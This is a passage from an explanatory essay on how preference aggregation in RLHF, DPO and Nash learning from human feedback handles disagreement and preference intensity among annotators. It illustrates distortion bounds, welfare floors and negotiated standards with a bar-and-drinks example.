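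Near-copies cause the same problem, because adding paraphrases of an answer is like showing that answer more often. The twelve colours of soft drink distorted the equal-variance rule similarly. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but somebody must first define how similar two answers are. They also warn that real reward models may lack some of the Borda rule's good properties, because a network scores all answers with the same parameters. When the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, for example, the fitted model can rank an answer below one that every annotator likes less.

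### Equal votes with different amounts at stake

Pooled comparisons omit more information than the Borda rule ignores. Suppose two populations both choose answer y over answer z 60 per cent of the time. In the first, everyone prefers y by 0.405, so each person chooses y with probability σ(0.405) = 0.6. In the second, 62 per cent of people prefer y by 3.35 and choose it about 96.6 per cent of the time, while the other 38 per cent prefer z by 6 and choose y about 0.2 per cent of the time. The overall rate is again 60 per cent.

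In the first population, the utility of y exceeds that of z by 0.405 on average. In the second, the average difference is 0.62 × 3.35 − 0.38 × 6 = −0.20, so z has the higher average utility. No method that uses only the 60 per cent figure can choose correctly for both populations, however many people answer.

The information disappears because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens. Raising an option's lead in utility from 0 to 3 raises its chance of being chosen from 50 to 95 per cent, but raising the lead from 3 to 6 adds less than 5 percentage points. If the curve were a straight line, the share of people choosing an option would reveal its average lead. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, for any continuous model of choice, developers can't reliably rank options by average utility from anonymous comparisons.

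### How much average utility pooling can lose

A method that sometimes picks the wrong option might still do nearly as well as the right one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by a method's distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. Each person in their model has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option, and chooses x over y with probability

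σ(β(u(x) − u(y))).

The number β is the same for everyone, and a larger β means less noise. If β is 4.6, a person chooses an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 about 99 per cent of the time.

Some distortion is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose β is 4.6 and the menu is long. One per cent of customers get a utility of 1 from a certain ginger beer and 0 from everything else. The other 99 per cent get 0 from the ginger beer and 0.0043 from every other drink. The few enthusiasts choose so consistently, and the many others so nearly at random, that every pair of drinks splits 50–50. Nothing in the data then picks out the ginger beer, although its average utility is 0.01 and that of the other drinks is 0.0043, a ratio of 2.34. In general, with enough options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

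(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large.

RLHF has a higher distortion. If training can make the system always choose the option with the top score, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is at most the square of this bound, or 5.5 when β is 4.6. But developers usually keep the trained model close to the original by limiting the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of its answers have changed. Under such a limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

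This can happen when people mostly compare options that the system can't offer. Suppose β is 10, and most comparisons involve a cocktail that the bar rarely has. For 999 customers in 1,000, the cocktail is worth 1, lemonade 0.1 and stout 0. For the remaining customer, stout is worth 1 and the others 0. Stout beats the cocktail in 0.10 per cent of comparisons, mostly because of that one customer, and lemonade beats it in 0.06 per cent. If the cocktail comes up several thousand times as often as the other two drinks, the software fits these comparisons closely and gives stout a higher score than lemonade. When the cocktail is unavailable, the assistant then chooses stout, which has an average utility of 0.001, over lemonade, which has 0.1.

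| | System can move freely | System must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β for large β, and at most about β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The cocktail example requires comparisons that differ greatly from what the trained system can produce, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs when the two match. The dispute about RLHF also continues, as Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up, co-written by Haghtalab and subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

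The same bounds apply to public rankings of language models. Chatbot Arena shows users answers from two anonymous models, asks which they prefer, and fits Bradley–Terry scores to the results. In the worst case, the top-ranked model's average utility could be about β times lower than that of a model further down.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, the method in the second row of the table, does not use scores. It sets up a game in which two versions of a system each produce an answer, and how well a version does depends on the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers its answer. The goal of training is to find a version that no permitted rival beats more than half the time. In practice, developers approximate this version by training the system against versions of itself.

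With a short list of options and no limit on how far the system may move, the result is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. Suppose 60 per cent of customers prefer beer to the soft drink, 70 per cent prefer the soft drink to cider, and 60 per cent prefer cider to beer. Whichever drink the assistant orders, a majority would prefer another. Under the maximal lottery, the assistant orders beer half the time and each of the other drinks a quarter of the time. Compared with an assistant that always orders beer, for instance, it loses by 20 percentage points when it orders the soft drink and wins by 20 when it orders cider. It orders the two equally often, so the assistants tie overall.

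To see why the method achieves the lowest possible distortion, let L = 1/4 be the slope of σ at zero and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β its average slope from 0 to β. Because utilities lie between 0 and 1, straight lines with these slopes bound the curve, and for any two options

P(x over y) − 1/2 ≤ β(L × U(x) − ℓ × U(y)),

where U is average utility. The inequality also holds on average for systems that randomise. The Nash-trained system N wins at least half the time against every permitted rival, including the rival B with the highest average utility. The left side is therefore at least zero when we put N for x and B for y, so U(B)/U(N) is at most L/ℓ. This equals the lower bound that applies to every method.

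The proof compares N with B directly, so it doesn't depend on how often other pairs came up. In the example where DPO's favourite depended on the share of the third answer, Nash learning always chooses the second answer, which narrowly beats both others and has the highest average. In the cocktail example it chooses lemonade, which 73 per cent of customers prefer to stout. Exact copies of an option don't change the result, but near-copies still can.

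However, Nash learning doesn't recover the strength of people's preferences. It chooses y in both of the populations that split 60–40, which is the wrong choice for the second. It also chooses the medium summary. Whenever one option beats every other by even a slim majority, an unrestricted Nash-trained system produces that option, so the 40 per cent of customers who hate beer would get beer every time. Someone who thought a fair method should sometimes serve the minority would need a different method.

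### Where the comparison between people comes in

Gölz and colleagues can speak of average utility only because their model already makes utilities comparable between people, by putting them all in a common range and giving everyone the same β.

A ratio of averages depends on where zero is, and the common range fixes that point. If we add 1 to every customer's utilities in the ginger beer example, nobody's choices change, but the averages become 1.01 and 1.0043, and their ratio falls from 2.34 to 1.006. A distortion of 2.34 is a meaningful loss only if a utility of 0 has a meaning, such as an answer of no use at all. Unlike the zero–one rule, the model doesn't stretch everyone's utilities to fill the range, so it allows some people to have more at stake than others. One person's utilities may run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0.4 to 0.5.

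It can measure how much each person has at stake only because β is the same for all. That makes choice noise the common unit, much as noticeable differences were for Edgeworth. In the second population, preferring z by 6 means preferring it by six units of one's own noise. If the people who prefer z choose twice as carefully as the others, each of their units represents half as much welfare. Their preference is then worth only 3 of the others' units, and the average favours y by 0.94. Annotators can therefore appear to have strong preferences because they are careful, or weak ones because they are tired.

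Shirali and colleagues assume a common unit of noise and prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of utilities gives the same ranking for every set of utilities consistent with people's choices. This rules out protecting the worst-off type of person, because choices reveal only differences between options, not anyone's level of utility. Sen's framework gives the same answer when we can compare gains between people but not levels. So the bounds measure how much developers lose by pooling answers if the comparison between people is already right, but they provide no evidence that it is right.

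### What more questions per person would reveal

We can tell the two 60–40 populations apart by asking each annotator to judge the same pair twice, provided they don't remember their first answer. In the first population, where everyone is nearly indifferent, 52 per cent give the same answer both times, compared with 96 per cent in the second.

Asking a person for a second judgement takes little extra effort, but the training method has to keep track of who gave which answers. RLHF and Nash learning don't, so the lower bound on distortion applies to them no matter how many comparisons each person makes. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same annotator to estimate how much people's leads vary, and correct DPO for that variation. In a small simulation, the correction moved the trained system closer to the one with the highest average utility.

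They also found a surprising way to use richer data. Suppose one person of each type judges every pair, and developers keep only the unanimous judgements. If Ann prefers y by 3 and Ben prefers z by 2, the odds that they agree on y rather than on z are

(e³ × e^(−2)) to 1,

or about 2.7 to 1, so 73 per cent of their unanimous judgements favour y. That is what the formula gives for a lead of 1, the sum of their leads. The cost is that they agree only about 16 per cent of the time, and the rest of the data goes to waste. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no loss function of this kind can use the disagreements and still find the best system. They tried the method on a language model with 8 billion parameters and three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Agreement between the reward model and the true average rose from 89.6 to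 93.9 per cent. Developers could instead train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores, which uses all the data but takes more training and storage.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) makes stronger assumptions and gets a stronger result. It describes each person's tastes by a list of weights on features, such as how sweet or strong a drink is. One comparison per person is enough to find only the average of these lists, while two are enough to find their whole distribution. Developers who know the distribution can pursue aims other than maximising the average. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one answer worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first.

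The proof assumes that the squares of the weights in each person's list add up to 1. This is another normalisation, like equalising variance, and it treats someone with strong feelings about drinks and someone with mild ones as if they felt equally strongly overall. The result that two questions reveal the distribution of tastes therefore depends on assuming away differences in overall strength.

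Developers could also ask people to choose the best of three options. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that these choices can identify correlations between people's utilities for different options, and that pairwise comparisons can't. Suppose customers are offered two drinks at a time from beer, ale and a soft drink, and each drink in a pair is chosen half the time. It could be that half the customers prefer both beer and ale to the soft drink and the other half prefer the soft drink to both, or that all six rankings are equally common. When all three drinks are offered together, half the customers choose the soft drink in the first case and a third do in the second.

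Letting annotators say that neither answer is better would also help. Perhaps most people in the first 60–40 population would choose this option and hardly anyone in the second would. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses feedback with a third option for this reason, and *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines how much of an observed split reflects lasting differences between people and how much comes from forcing them to choose. But the third option doesn't distinguish indifference from incomplete preferences, so developers would still need a follow-up question like the one about Ann's 50 cents.

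### Following a randomly drawn annotator

Measures of average utility don't show who gains and who loses. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) examine this for systems that repeatedly choose between two options, in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume each person's utility from an option is a weighted sum of that option's features. They measure a person's welfare from a system by how much better its choices are for that person than choices made by coin toss.

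If the training questions resemble those the system later faces, pooled training gives each person the same average welfare as a lottery would. For each question, the lottery draws one of the people who labelled it and follows that person's answer. In the first table's example, a system that follows a random customer orders beer over the soft drink, and beer over cider, 60 per cent of the time each. A system that follows the fitted scores orders beer over the soft drink 42 per cent of the time and beer over cider 78 per cent of the time. Averaged over the three pairs, each drink is chosen as often under one method as under the other, so each customer's average welfare is the same under both. This follows from the equation behind the Borda result, which makes the fitted choices match people's choices on average. The equivalence holds for a system that chooses with the probabilities its scores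 imply. A system that always took the higher-scoring option would never order beer over the soft drink.

In such a lottery, an annotator who answers more questions has more influence. Whoever recruits the annotators therefore decides, knowingly or not, how much weight each person gets.

The lottery protects against exaggeration. If the assistant adds up the utilities that Ann and Ben report, Ann can double her numbers and get beer instead of the soft drink. If it draws one of them at random and orders their favourite, doubling her numbers changes nothing, and lying about which drink she prefers can only hurt her. Economists call a method strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a broader family of methods, which settle each question by some form of vote, is also strategyproof.

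Pooled training belongs to this family only if annotators always choose the option they prefer. If their choices are noisy, they can exaggerate without misreporting which option is better. A customer who prefers beer by 0.405 would honestly pick it 60 per cent of the time. If she picks it every time, the software will estimate that her preference is very strong. Methods designed to measure intensity better, by asking what annotators would pay or timing their answers, give people who know the rule more ways to gain from exaggerating.

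Because the lottery ignores intensity, it almost always follows the majority, even when nearly everyone slightly prefers one option and a few people desperately need the other. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its worst-case distortion has no limit. They then looked for such distortion in four sets of real choices, about allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, deciding whom a self-driving car should spare, and comparing answers from language models. The worst-case pattern didn't occur, so the lottery lost only a limited share of the best achievable average utility. In the kidney and food data, people's preferences differed more in strength than in direction. But the researchers estimated strength from how consistently each person chose, so some of those differences may reflect how carefully people chose.

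### Floors on harm

The language-model data came from 2,387 annotators. Some of them were worse off than they would have been under a coin toss, whether the system maximised average utility, was trained on pooled judgements or followed a randomly chosen annotator. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore propose setting a minimum level of welfare for each person and maximising average welfare subject to that minimum.

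Suppose the assistant orders beer with probability p and the soft drink otherwise. Compared with a coin toss, Ann gains 4(p − 0.5) and Ben gains 6(0.5 − p). Maximising the sum sets p to 0, which gives Ben 3 and Ann −2. If the programmer rules out any loss greater than 1, p rises to 0.25, and Ann gets −1 and Ben 1.5. If nobody may do worse than under a coin toss, p must be 0.5. When a limit on losses changes the choice, it has the same effect as extra weight on the person it protects. Here it raises Ann's weight from 1 to 1.5, the weight at which the two drinks tie.

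A floor of zero doesn't require comparing Ann with Ben, because it only guarantees that each does at least as well as under a coin toss. A floor that limits each person's loss to a fraction of the most they could have gained doesn't require a comparison either. But limiting everyone's loss to 1 unit assumes that a unit means the same for both, and so does setting the floor as high as the worst-off person allows. The programmer also has to choose how much weight each person's utility gets in the sum that the floors restrict.

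On the language-model data, higher floors removed the worst losses but lowered the average. Most of this drop came from a few annotators whose floors restricted the system. Whether they deserve this protection depends on why they disagree with the rest. An annotator who needs answers suited to a disability has a better claim to it than one who wants every answer in capitals, but the method treats both alike.

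### Standards instead of sums

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that combining preferences is the wrong aim. They argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. A good bartender, for example, serves people in turn, refuses to serve drunk drivers and doesn't push the expensive whisky, rather than trying to maximise the customers' total utility. Customers who want very different drinks can agree on these standards.

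*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues in part that preference data mix people's values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. A person who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or afraid of her parents. Filtering out these influences would again require an independent view of what is good for people. Preferences also leave out reasons. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another ranks them the other way, a reward model records two opposite rankings. If the groups could discuss their reasons, one might persuade the other, or they might find a rule that meets both concerns.

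Edelman and colleagues don't think written principles are enough either, because a word like "harmful" can be interpreted in too many ways. They want representations of values that include the purpose of each value and how the values support one another, but they concede that work on these is still mostly theoretical.

However, negotiated standards still settle trade-offs between people. If the customers agree that shared drinks should be non-alcoholic, Ben gets his favourite and Ann gives up 4 of her units every time. Judging whether that standard is fair to her requires comparing her loss with his gain. The result of a negotiation also depends on what happens if it fails, as in the example where the bar offered free water. It depends on who takes part too, and people who were never invited may bear most of the losses.

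Defenders of negotiated standards can accept this and still prefer them. Ann and Ben may be able to agree to take turns without agreeing on how much either of them gains. Ann can object to a stated rule, whereas pooled training settles the trade-off without anyone stating it. Shirali and colleagues, who favour averaging, also say that how to combine people's interests is a social and political question. But if Ben arrives very thirsty after a run when it is Ann's turn, a fixed rota will give him a beer he doesn't much like. To allow an exception, they have to decide how thirsty he must be before his need outweighs her turn.
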